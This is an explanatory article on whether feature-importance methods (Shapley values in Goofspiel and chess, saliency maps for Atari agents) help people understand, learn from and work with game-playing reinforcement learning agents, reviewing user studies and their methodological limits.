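# Explaining learned game strategies to people: does feature importance help them learn and decide?

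## What a learned strategy is and how an explanation of it can be tested

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of learning programs understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Games suit this method well because they have fixed rules and a score, and a program can practise them without limit. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at several games, and professionals now study their moves. But the programs don't explain their moves, so a person who wants to know why a move is good has to work it out alone.

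One common remedy is to score each part of the situation (a card, a chess piece, a patch of the screen) by how much it influenced the program's choice. Fujii (2023), in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, computed such scores for a card game and expected similar methods to help people learn from programs and make decisions with them. The work involved no players, so it did not test this expectation. Fujii also conceded that the scores show only which features the program treats as important. Only experiments on people can show whether such scores, or richer kinds of explanation, help anyone, and these experiments are fairly rare. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that 55 of the field's 238 papers it counted included a user study.

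### One position on a small board

Take noughts and crosses, with X to move in this position:

```
X | X | .
O | O | .
. | . | .
```

A program that plays X here is an agent, which means it chooses actions in a game. Its learned strategy, or policy, is the rule, found by training, for choosing an action in each situation. Suppose a win gives a reward of +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The value of a position is the agent's estimate of the reward it will get from there. A Q-value is its estimate of the reward it will get if it makes a particular move and then follows the policy.

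The correct Q-values here assume an opponent who makes no mistakes. Playing the top-right square completes the top row and wins, so its Q-value is +1. The middle-right square blocks O and leads to a draw, so its Q-value is 0. Each of the three bottom squares has a Q-value of −1, because O then completes the middle row. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value plays top right, so the value of the whole position is +1. In symbols, V(s) = max Q(s, a), where s is the situation, a is an action, and the maximum is over all legal actions.

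A real agent only estimates these numbers. After modest training, its estimates might be 0.8, 0.1 and −0.6, and after bad training, they might rank the moves in the wrong order. An explanation of the agent describes those estimates, so it can be as accurate for a bad move as for a good one.

Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so an agent can keep its estimates in a table. Backgammon has about 10²⁰. For games of that size, designers usually replace the table with a neural network, a long calculation that takes the board as input and produces values or move probabilities. The calculation uses up to millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each weight helps evaluate a great many positions, and no single weight stands for "complete the row". *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about attempts to explain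 such agents, whose strategy is implicit in continuous parameters that people cannot interpret.

Many strong agents also search, playing out possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The justification for that move then depends on thousands of continuations that the agent examined and rejected, more than anyone has time to read.

Putting the strategy into a readable form does not always help people understand it. Ai and colleagues describe early programs that learned chess endgames as decision trees, which are branching series of explicit questions about the position. Chess experts could read every step but still had trouble understanding the trees because they were so complex.

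### Kinds of explanation

A feature is one piece of the input, and a feature-importance explanation scores how much each feature influenced a choice or an outcome. One way to get the scores is perturbation, which means removing, blurring or changing a feature and measuring how the agent's output shifts. In the position above, if the X in the corner is erased, the top-right move no longer wins. O replies by completing the middle row, and the move's Q-value drops from +1 to −1. Erasing the other X has the same effect, while erasing either O changes nothing because the top row still wins. The scores are therefore 2 for each X and 0 for each O, and drawing them as highlights on the board gives a saliency map with two bright Xs. Shapley values are a more elaborate version that averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed, so features that matter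 only in combination also get credit.

These scores are correct, but someone who had never seen the game could study them for a long time without learning that three in a row wins. They also don't show that O was one move from winning, because both Os score zero.

The experiments test several richer kinds of explanation as well:

- Reward decomposition splits an action's expected reward into named gains and losses. In a maze game, turning left might be worth +30 for food and −50 for danger from a ghost, while turning right is worth +10 for food and carries no danger. A player can see at once that the ghost decided the matter.
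- A strategy summary is a short selection of situations or clips that shows how an agent behaves over a whole game. HIGHLIGHTS, one of the algorithms that Saulières describes, uses Q-values to pick out important moments and adds what came just before and after each one.
- A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different action. Had the top-middle square been empty, the agent would have blocked O at middle right.
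- A rationale is a reason in words, such as "this completes the top row before O can complete the middle one". Some rationales come from models that researchers trained on explanations people had written for an agent's moves. Such a rationale can sound sensible and have little to do with how the agent arrived at the move.
- Rules state the strategy in general form: complete your own line if you can, and otherwise block your opponent's. They apply to positions the player has not seen yet, provided the player can remember them and carry them out.
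- Example positions with lines of play show what would follow from a move. For the blocking move above, the line runs X middle right, O top right, X bottom left, and the game ends in a draw. Chess books have always taught this way.

### Four outcomes to measure

An explanation can help in at least four senses. Understanding the agent means being able to describe, predict or recognise what it does and why. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list several tests of understanding, including whether people can predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or identify a change in the situation that would have changed its choice. Aided play is how well a person chooses while the explanation is in view. Learning means choosing better in new situations after the explanation has gone. Team performance is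 how well a person and an agent do when they act or decide together, and the fair comparison is with how well each does alone.

Learning is the oldest of these standards in this literature. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning (restated in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also communicates what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than they would have after studying the data alone. By Michie's standard, calling a strategy interpretable does not show that people can use it.

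Success on one outcome is weak evidence of success on another. Suppose a chess puzzle has 35 legal moves, only one of which wins, and a saliency map highlights the queen. The queen has 12 legal moves, including the winning one. A solver who guesses among the queen's moves succeeds one time in 12, compared with one time in 35 when guessing among all legal moves, and a solver with some skill will gain more than that. But if the next puzzle has no highlights and is won by a knight move, this improvement in aided play doesn't carry over, because the highlight gave away part of the first answer without teaching the solver anything.

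A person could also learn to predict an agent perfectly without playing any better. For example, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained one of their agents to lose its lives in Ms. Pac-Man as fast as possible. Someone else might learn excellent rules from a strong agent and still work poorly with it, by overruling it in the positions where it is right.

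If an explanation names the agent's next action, people can predict that action by copying it from the explanation, so asking them to predict it doesn't test whether they understand the strategy. Gyevnar and Towers point out that a next-action test therefore rules out some explanations that would be useful in practice.

### Comparisons, chance and satisfaction

If twenty players solve 5 out of 10 puzzles, study explanations for an hour, and then solve 7 out of 10 new ones, this before-and-after comparison alone is weak evidence that the explanations helped. The players may have improved just from spending an hour on chess, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. A control group addresses both problems by spending the same time on the same puzzles without explanations. If its members also go from 5 to 7, the explanations contributed nothing.

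Experimenters can randomly assign each person to one condition and compare the groups. They can also put every person through both conditions, so that differences in skill between people don't affect the comparison. They then have to vary the order, because people benefit from practice by the time they reach the second condition.

Chance level is the score that guessing would produce. Towers and colleagues asked people which of four goals an agent was pursuing, so chance was 25%, and an explanation that left people at 27% would have barely helped them. On puzzles with 35 legal moves and one solution, chance is about 3%, so a score of 27% would be far above it.

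Many studies also ask people how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the agent, or how well they felt they understood it. These answers matter to a designer because people may ignore a tool they dislike. But the answers are opinions, so an experimenter has to record them separately from performance. One reason, given in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), is that people's reports of their own understanding may depend on how well they already know the subject. That study scored people's predictions instead.

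An experiment from outside games shows how much these distinctions can matter. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, gave recommendations to some of them:

| What people saw | Number of people | Correct answers |
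|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18 | 46% |
| Recommendation only | 19 | 68% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 65 | 74% |

Chance on a yes-or-no question is 50%, so the people without help were roughly guessing. Most of the 28-point improvement came from the recommendation. The explanation added six points (p = .02, meaning that if explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in fifty). Without the group that saw recommendations but no explanations, the whole gain could have been mistaken for an effect of explaining. Anyone who copied every recommendation would have scored 75%, so the people and the AI together did no better than the AI alone.

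Each of the 65 participants saw two kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. One kind showed photographs of similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the recommendation was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% of the time with the lists. Yet 63% of the participants said they preferred the AI that gave the lists.

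In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested understanding by having 183 people predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. Accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation, and this time 62% preferred the similar meals. A researcher who ran only this task would have seen no difference in performance between the two kinds and misjudged which one people like to work with. Both experiments gave the same main results when the team repeated them, but the baseline groups were small and the task was not a game, so the exact percentages should not carry over to chess or Ms. Pac-Man. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks gave different results because they take different amounts of mental effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but when making a decision they can skip it and follow the recommendation.

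## Goofspiel: Shapley values for a card game

Goofspiel is a bidding game for two players. Each player holds a set of cards numbered from 1 to k, and a third set, shuffled and face down, supplies the prizes. Each round, the players turn up one prize card, then each secretly chooses a card from their hand, and they reveal their choices together. The higher card wins the number of points shown on the prize card, and equal cards win nothing. The players then discard all three cards. After k rounds, the player with more points wins.

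A player can use each card only once, so a high card spent on this prize is not available for a better one later. Predictable play is also a weakness, because an opponent who can guess the next card can beat it with one only slightly higher. A strong agent therefore randomizes its moves, playing each card with a certain probability.

Fujii described each situation in Goofspiel by four features: the centre card (the prize now on the table), the deck (the prizes still to come), the cards left in the opponent's hand, and the difference in points. The features do not include the player's own hand, which the player always sees because it determines which moves are legal.

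### Sharing credit between features

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who cooperated to produce it. To explain an agent, researchers treat the features as the players and the agent's output as the payoff.

Take an agent that may or may not play its highest card, and suppose that the probability depends on what the agent can see. The numbers here are invented:

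| Visible features | Probability of playing the highest card |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| Centre card only | 50% |
| Deck only | 40% |
| Centre card and deck | 90% |

If the centre card comes first, it raises the probability from 30% to 50%, a gain of 20 points. If it comes after the deck, it raises the probability from 40% to 90%, a gain of 50 points. The average of these gains, 35 points, is the centre card's Shapley value. The deck adds 10 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its value is 25 points. The two values add up to 60 points, the total increase from 30% to 90%.

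For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are visible, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is how much adding i to S changes the output. With two features, both shares are 1/2, which gives the plain averages above. With four, each feature has eight differences. The two where i comes first or last have weight 1/4 each, and the other six have weight 1/12 each.

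Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Features that always make the same difference get equal shares, and a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. If a payoff is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

Hiding one feature at a time and recording the change can miss features that matter. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 members, with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats, where a vote passes with a simple majority. Any two parties can pass a vote, so removing one party from the full coalition changes nothing, and this test gives every party zero. Testing each party alone also gives zero, because no party has a majority by itself. The Shapley value gives each party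 1/3, including the party with two seats, because each completes the majority in a third of the possible orders in which the parties can join.

### Scores for the game

Fujii's first method measures how much each feature is worth to someone playing Goofspiel well. It hides some of the four features from one player, who must then treat situations that look alike in the same way, while the opponent still sees everything. An algorithm then approximates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It runs through sampled parts of the game ten million times, shifting probability towards the cards that would have done better.

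Fujii repeated the calculation for all 16 combinations of visible and hidden features in the five-card game, recorded the expected return of the handicapped player each time, and put the 16 results into the Shapley formula:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Centre card | 0.298 |
| Deck | 0.295 |
| Opponent's hand | 0.096 |
| Points | 0.101 |

The four scores add up to 0.79, the gap in expected return between seeing all four features and seeing none. As Fujii notes, the ranking fits the common-sense strategy of playing high cards for high prizes and saving them while high prizes remain in the deck.

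The individual results also support averaging over all combinations of features. Hiding any one feature while showing the other three lowered performance by about the same amount, so that test alone would have made the four seem about equally important. Showing only the opponent's hand or only the points was barely better than showing nothing, but each made a clear difference when combined with other features.

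### Scores for one decision

The second method explains why a particular agent favours a particular card. Fujii trained an agent on the four-card game until even a perfect opponent could gain only 0.006 against it on average. For a given position, the method first finds a baseline, the agent's average probability of playing each card over random situations with the same hand. It then scores a feature, for example the centre card, as follows:

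1. Draw a substitute situation in which the player holds the same cards.
2. Put the features in a random order.
3. Build a mixed situation that takes the centre card, and every feature before it in the order, from the real position and the rest from the substitute.
4. Build another that is the same except that the centre card also comes from the substitute.
5. Record how the agent's probability of playing each card differs between the two.

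The score is the average over a million repetitions. Fujii worked through two positions, both with a 3 as the centre card. In the first, the player holds 1, 2 and 4 and is two points behind. The opponent holds 1, 2 and 3, and the prizes 1 and 4 are still in the deck. In the second, the player holds 1 and 4 and is three points ahead. The opponent holds 3 and 4, and the last prize is the 4.

| | Hand 1, 2, 4: card 1 | Card 2 | Card 4 | Hand 1, 4: card 1 | Card 4 |
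|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.5% | 35.3% | 32.2% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Centre card | −16.3 | +16.1 | +0.2 | +5.4 | −5.4 |
| Deck | −9.6 | +16.9 | −7.3 | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| Opponent's hand | −6.5 | +12.7 | −6.2 | +3.8 | −3.8 |
| Points | not scored | not scored | not scored | +4.2 | −4.2 |
| Agent's choice | 0.1% | 81.0% | 18.9% | 67.0% | 33.0% |

With three cards in hand, the agent's probability of playing the 2 starts at 35.3%, and the centre card, the deck and the opponent's hand lift it to 81.0%. Fujii left the points out there because the other information already fixes them at −2. (With two cards in hand the scores for card 1 add up to 67.4% instead of 67.0%, a small gap that Fujii doesn't explain.)

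The centre card is a 3 in both positions, but it lowers the chance of playing the 1 by 16.3 points in one and raises it by 5.4 points in the other. Both values can be correct because the hands differ, so the baselines differ too, and a player who holds a 2 has another low card to play besides the 1. But the two values don't give a learner one rule for what to do when a 3 comes up.

Averaging the scores over more positions would not produce the rule either. Beechey and colleagues proved that, for their own version of these scores, each feature's contribution to each action averages exactly zero over the situations an agent meets in its own play, because the scores measure departures from the agent's average behaviour.

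### The missing consequences

In the two-card position, the rules of Goofspiel are enough to work out why an agent should mix its cards. If the player plays the 1, the opponent wins the three points and levels the score, and the last prize then decides the game. If the player plays the 4, the outcome depends on whether the opponent has matched it:

| | Opponent plays 3 | Opponent plays 4 |
|---|---|---|
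| Player plays 1 | Draw | Win |
| Player plays 4 | Win | Loss |

Count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and let p be the probability of playing the 1. The player's expected reward is 1 − p if the opponent plays the 3, and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if the opponent plays the 4. The best p makes these equal, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one card over the other. That gives p = 2/3, very close to the agent's 67.0%.

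The small table of outcomes explains the number, and someone who understands the table could work out similar endings on their own. The feature scores divide the same rise, from 49.5% to 67.0%, almost equally among four features. They don't show what the opponent might do or what would happen if the other card were played.

The same kind of reasoning shows that the agent's choice in the three-card position is poor. Playing the 2 loses the game if the opponent plays the 3, because the opponent then leads by five and the player can win back at most four. Against either of the opponent's other cards, the 2 wins with correct play afterwards. The 4 wins against the 3 and loses otherwise, so choosing at random between the 2 and the 4, with equal odds, would win half the time whatever the opponent did. The agent plays the 2 81% of the time, so an opponent who always plays the 3 will win at least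 81% of games from here. The mistake probably has little effect on the agent's overall results, because the position arises only after an opponent has spent the 4 on a prize worth 2. But the scores for this choice look as orderly as those for the sound decision.

### Hidden features and impossible situations

Every Shapley score depends on an assumption about what the agent would do if a feature were hidden. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that turns right at a junction, where a sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. Suppose one car follows the arrow, ignores the distance and picks a direction at random if the arrow is hidden. Its arrow scores 0.5 and its distance scores 0. If another car turns right when it can see either the arrow or the distance of 10 miles, each feature scores 0.25. Both cars do the same thing when the whole sign is visible,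 so watching them in normal traffic would not show which scores were right.

One of two common ways to fill in a hidden feature is to draw it independently of the visible ones. A feature that the agent never uses then scores zero, as it should, but the method also creates situations that can't occur. Fujii's mixed situations have this problem. For example, if there is a 3 in the centre and the substitute deck also contains a 3, the same prize card is in two places. Fujii uses the baseline probabilities when a mixed situation can't occur, so part of a score can reflect this workaround rather than the agent's behaviour.

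Beechey and colleagues prefer the alternative of drawing the hidden features only from real situations that match the visible ones. This avoids impossible cases, but it can give credit to a feature the agent ignores. If the car meets a right arrow only at 10 miles and a left arrow only at 2 miles, the distance reveals the arrow, and the two features get equal scores even if the car's program never reads the distance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features rise and fall together, ranking one above the other is effectively a coin flip.

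Scores for single features also hide how features work together. In the invented example above, the centre card alone adds 20 points, the deck alone adds 10, and the two together add 60. The Shapley formula splits the extra 30 points from the combination equally between the two features, so someone who sees only the final scores of 35 and 25 can't tell that the combination mattered.

This is a serious loss in Go, where a stone's role depends heavily on the stones around it. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, therefore scored groups of stones. They examined ten stones at a time in positions played by KataGo, a very strong Go program, and found that 80–85% of the possible combinations had a negligible effect on its evaluation. A short list of groups might then be enough to explain the evaluation. But many of the groups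 that did matter were large, which made them hard to understand and unlikely to turn up in another game.

### Choices, results and forecasts

Some feature scores are misleading because they don't measure what the reader wants to know. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) criticised earlier researchers for applying the Shapley formula to an agent's value estimates and treating the result as an explanation of its play. In one of their counterexamples, a game of noughts and crosses, X has to block O at once or lose. The opponent never makes a mistake, so an agent that plays perfectly draws every game, and the value of every position it reaches is 0. Hiding squares can't change a value estimate that is always 0, so all nine squares score zero, including the two Os that make the block necessary.

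The opposite error is also possible. In a small grid where the best move is always north, Beechey and colleagues found that the agent's vertical coordinate scored −0.5 in one of the squares furthest from the goal. The expected reward is 8 in the two far squares and 9 in the two near ones, so the forecast with no information is 8.5, and learning that the agent is far away lowers it to 8. The coordinate helps predict the reward, but without it the agent would still go north and collect the same amount.

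Their framework, which they extended in 2025, separates a feature's influence on the agent's choice of action, on the resulting reward, and on the forecast of that reward. To score the influence on reward, they hide features from the agent in a single position, let it choose an action using the remaining features, and then let it play normally. In the noughts-and-crosses position, the two threatening Os now get the highest scores.

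The scores for choice, reward and forecast can differ in sign. In a miniature version of Mastermind, the secret code is AA, AB, BA or BB. An agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue scores high for the agent's next choice and for its reward, because it narrows the options to AB and BA. It scores negative for the forecast, because an answer of zero letters would have left only BB. A player who saw just one of these scores, without knowing which, could easily misjudge whether the clue was good news.

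This is a good reply to the charge that feature scores are ambiguous, but Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning, and that people may read too much into them. They also report that they misread some of their own results in the 2023 paper after accidentally swapping the contributions of two coordinates. They call for user studies to test whether the scores help anyone in practice.

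Calculating Shapley values also takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. A 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper was about the largest that Beechey and colleagues could handle exactly. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a neural network to estimate the scores instead. This makes larger games feasible, but the estimates can at best match the exact scores, with all their limits.

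### The impossibility theorems

Someone who studies an agent often wants to know how it would respond to a small change, such as whether it would still play the 2 if the prize were worth a little less. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that the scores from a large class of methods, including Shapley values, can be no better than random guessing for answering such questions.

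A model with a single feature shows why. The scores must add up to the difference between the current output and the average output over the baseline, so the only feature gets the whole difference. If the output is 0.8 and the average is 0.5, the score is 0.3. The score is the same whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, because curves of all three kinds can pass through the same point and have the same average. The algebra is harder with more features, but the problem is similar. The scores depend on how the model behaves across the whole baseline, and a flexible model can behave quite differently close to the situation in question.

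The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of their scores. Shapley values meet both conditions.
- The model can be flexible enough to bend sharply, as neural networks can. Linear models are exempt because they respond to a change in the same way everywhere.
- The features are continuous or take many different values.
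- The baseline includes situations outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

The theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* do not obviously apply to four-card Goofspiel, since its features take few values. A game that an agent plays from the pixels on a screen is much closer to the case they cover. The theorems are also about the worst case, so they show that the scores can fail but not how often. But in the paper's experiments the scores also performed close to random guessing, so the failures are not limited to models designed to cause them.

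Testing the model directly works better. To find out whether an agent would still play the 2 for a smaller prize, one can change the prize and run the agent again. Broad questions take many runs, but this method does answer them. The theorems don't rule out that scores help people in some other way, such as by directing their attention.

### Shapley values for chess pieces

Chess players have long analysed positions by imagining that a piece was missing. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) automates this with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and SHAP, a widely used software package for estimating Shapley values. The method removes different sets of pieces, up to 10,000 sets per position, and gives Stockfish a tenth of a second to evaluate each resulting board. It converts each evaluation into White's probability of winning and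 calculates every piece's average contribution. The baseline is a board with only the two kings, which is a certain draw and counts as 0.5.

Some of the results match what a teacher would point out. In one position, the white rook contributes 0.56 to White's side, while the black rook, hemmed in by pawns, contributes only 0.32 to Black's. In another, a white pawn helps Black because it blocks White's own checkmate. Fixed values for each type of piece would not capture either effect.

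But the reader has to work out the reason for the scores. In Spinnato's example, the black queen scores lowest of Black's pieces and a white bishop scores very high. Spinnato suggests that this could lead a novice to notice that the bishop has pinned the queen, but only a novice who already knows what a pin is and thinks to look for one would do so. The queen's low score is equally consistent with its being out of play on the far side of the board.

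Chess has the same problems as Goofspiel. Removing pieces can produce an illegal position, such as one in which the side to move already has the opponent's king in check. Spinnato then tries giving the move to the other side and, if that fails, scores the board as a draw. Kings can't be removed, so they get no score. The scores therefore can't highlight the quiet king move that was the winning idea in a famous game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov. The calculation also becomes impractical with more than about 14 pieces besides the kings, which excludes most openings and many middlegames.

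A piece's score doesn't even answer the chess player's original question of what would happen without it. In a position with a black queen against two white rooks, removing one rook lowers the evaluation from 50% to 27.7%, a drop of 22.3 points. The rook's Shapley value averages this drop with the effects of removing the rook from boards where the queen, the other rook or both are already gone.

Spinnato writes that the importance of a piece "does not tell you what to do", but suggests it might help a player choose which moves to try first. In a puzzle where White has to force mate in two, the white knight contributes little, so a solver might start by moving something else. Spinnato has not tested this on learners, although other researchers have given chess players puzzles with the important pieces highlighted.

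### The case for heuristics

Fujii argues that feature importance can still help people understand complicated strategies and give them better heuristics, or rough rules that usually work. The scores for the whole game support this claim better than the scores for single decisions. They measure how much worse a player does without a piece of information, so they don't depend on what one agent happens to do in one position. They also suggest how a beginner who can't keep track of everything in Goofspiel could play, which is to look at the prize and remember which prizes are left before trying to count the opponent's cards.

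From that advice, a beginner learns where to look but not which card to play. To calculate the combined value of the centre card and the deck, Fujii's method must compute near-equilibrium play for a player who sees only those two features and their own hand. This produces a complete, simplified strategy for Goofspiel, which would probably be more useful to a learner than the numbers 0.298 and 0.295.

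## Breakout: saliency maps that show what an agent looks at

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and scores points, and the player loses a life if the ball gets past the paddle. Goofspiel has four features to score for importance, but an agent that plays an Atari game from the screen takes in thousands of pixels, so researchers usually present the importance scores as a saliency map. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced a popular way of making these maps and tested whether they helped people understand two Breakout agents.

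### Blurring the screen

Each agent was a neural network with two outputs, its policy and its value estimate V. To find out how much one spot on the screen mattered, the team blurred the current frame around that spot, left the earlier frames alone, and ran the network again. The altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the original frame, A is a copy blurred all over, and (i, j) is the chosen spot. M is a mask that is strongest at that spot and fades out over a few pixels, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame blurred only around (i, j). Blurring the ball mostly makes its position less certain. A grey square would hide the ball just as well, but it would also add edges and a shape that the network might react to.

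The network gives each action a a raw number uₐ, and a higher number means a higher probability. If u′ and V′ are the outputs after the blur, the spot's two saliency scores are

S_policy = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

S_value = ½ (V − V′)²

The team repeated this every five pixels, or at 256 spots on an 80 × 80 frame, and coloured the policy scores blue and the value scores red. The network processes the whole screen at once, so "what the agent looks at" is shorthand for the places where a blur changes its output.

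Squaring the differences removes their signs. Suppose the raw numbers for left, stay and right are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1, the agent no longer prefers any move, and the ball's score is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If the blur instead changes them to 3, 1 and −1, the agent prefers left more strongly, but the ball's score is still 1, so both cases look the same on the map.

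### The agent with hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues built an agent that could score well for the wrong reasons, to test whether the maps would expose it. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, marking the move a strong expert agent was most likely to make, and trained a new agent to imitate the expert. This "overfit" agent could do well by using the hints and ignoring the game. A control agent was trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to use the ball, paddle and bricks. Both kinds of agent reached at least human-level scores, and the team could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested.

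The team then showed Breakout videos of one overfit and one control agent to 31 students at Oregon State University. The students first watched the plain videos and answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

| What the students saw | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
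|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18, but this is not overwhelming evidence of good judgement. If the 26 students who chose an agent the second time had picked at random, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would have occurred about one time in 13.

The answers about what each agent relied on changed more. After watching the plain videos, 67.7% of the students named the ball as the overfit agent's main source of information. With the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. The team suggests this was probably because the maps showed the agent also tracking the paddle and bricks. Nobody knows the right answer for the control agent, so this drop doesn't show whether the students understood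 it better or worse.

The order of the videos is a weakness because every student saw the plain version first. When they saw the maps, they had already watched both agents once and knew the questions. Some might have noticed the hint pixels on a second viewing even without the maps, and some might have taken the highlights as a sign that their first answer was wrong. A separate group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much of the change came from repetition. Still, repetition is unlikely to explain most of the result for the overfit agent. Because 21 students named the ball the first time, at most 10 could have named the hint pixels, compared with 21 who named them with the maps.

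Feature importance is most useful for a task like this, because the students had to say which input the agent used, which is what the scores measure. A chess player who sees the same kind of map usually wants to know which move to play, while a developer may only need to learn that an agent depends on something that will be missing later. Even here, the students had to infer for themselves that an agent that uses the hints would fail without them. At least three of the 21 who named the hint pixels did not choose the control agent as more robust.

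### Turning highlights into claims

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues checked their maps against a known answer only in the case of the hint pixels. For ordinary agents, the team inferred the strategy from the map and the agent's play. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball was approaching, the map highlighted almost only the agent's paddle, so the team concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable game. In Breakout, strong players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears many bricks. When the far left of the wall lit up on the value map, the team wrote that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode".

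These are reasonable guesses, but the maps don't test them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 interpreted bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment, and one of those just collected more maps. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

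Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed a standard form for such claims: an object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a particular situation, which leads it to behave in a particular way. Each part suggests an experiment. They ran the experiments in Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which a researcher can move any object or change any number and let the game draw the new screen. This avoids a weakness of blurring, which feeds the network pictures the game could never produce. They trained their own agents and made three kinds of saliency map, including the blurred kind.

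In Breakout, they tested the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. An agent that recognises tunnels should respond to one wherever it is, so they shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The bright area on the saliency map did not follow the tunnel. It faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, so its brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

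The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the agent's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned different amounts of reward under each change, usually because it died earlier, yet the saliency of the score hardly differed from normal play. The score did affect the agent, as the map suggested, but the map gave almost no indication of which changes would lower its reward the most.

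The last claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. In normal play, the blurred maps weakly supported this, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to +0.13. Something other than distance apparently made nearby enemies slightly brighter in normal play.

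Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but that explaining its behavior requires experiments. The evidence that the maps themselves are inaccurate is less complete. An agent that nearly always digs on one side of the wall might learn about tunnels only on that side. A map that goes dim when the tunnel moves would then be accurate, and a person who assumed the agent had a general idea of a tunnel would be wrong. The Breakout and enemy tests also measured only saliency, so they don't show whether the agent changed where it sent the ball or how it avoided enemies. But a researcher who has only the original map can't distinguish a general skill from a narrow habit, so experiments are needed even if the map is accurate.

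### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A later study of Pong shows that a saliency map can highlight the wrong input without anyone noticing. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that saliency maps for ordinary Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles, roughly what a person would watch. When they hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

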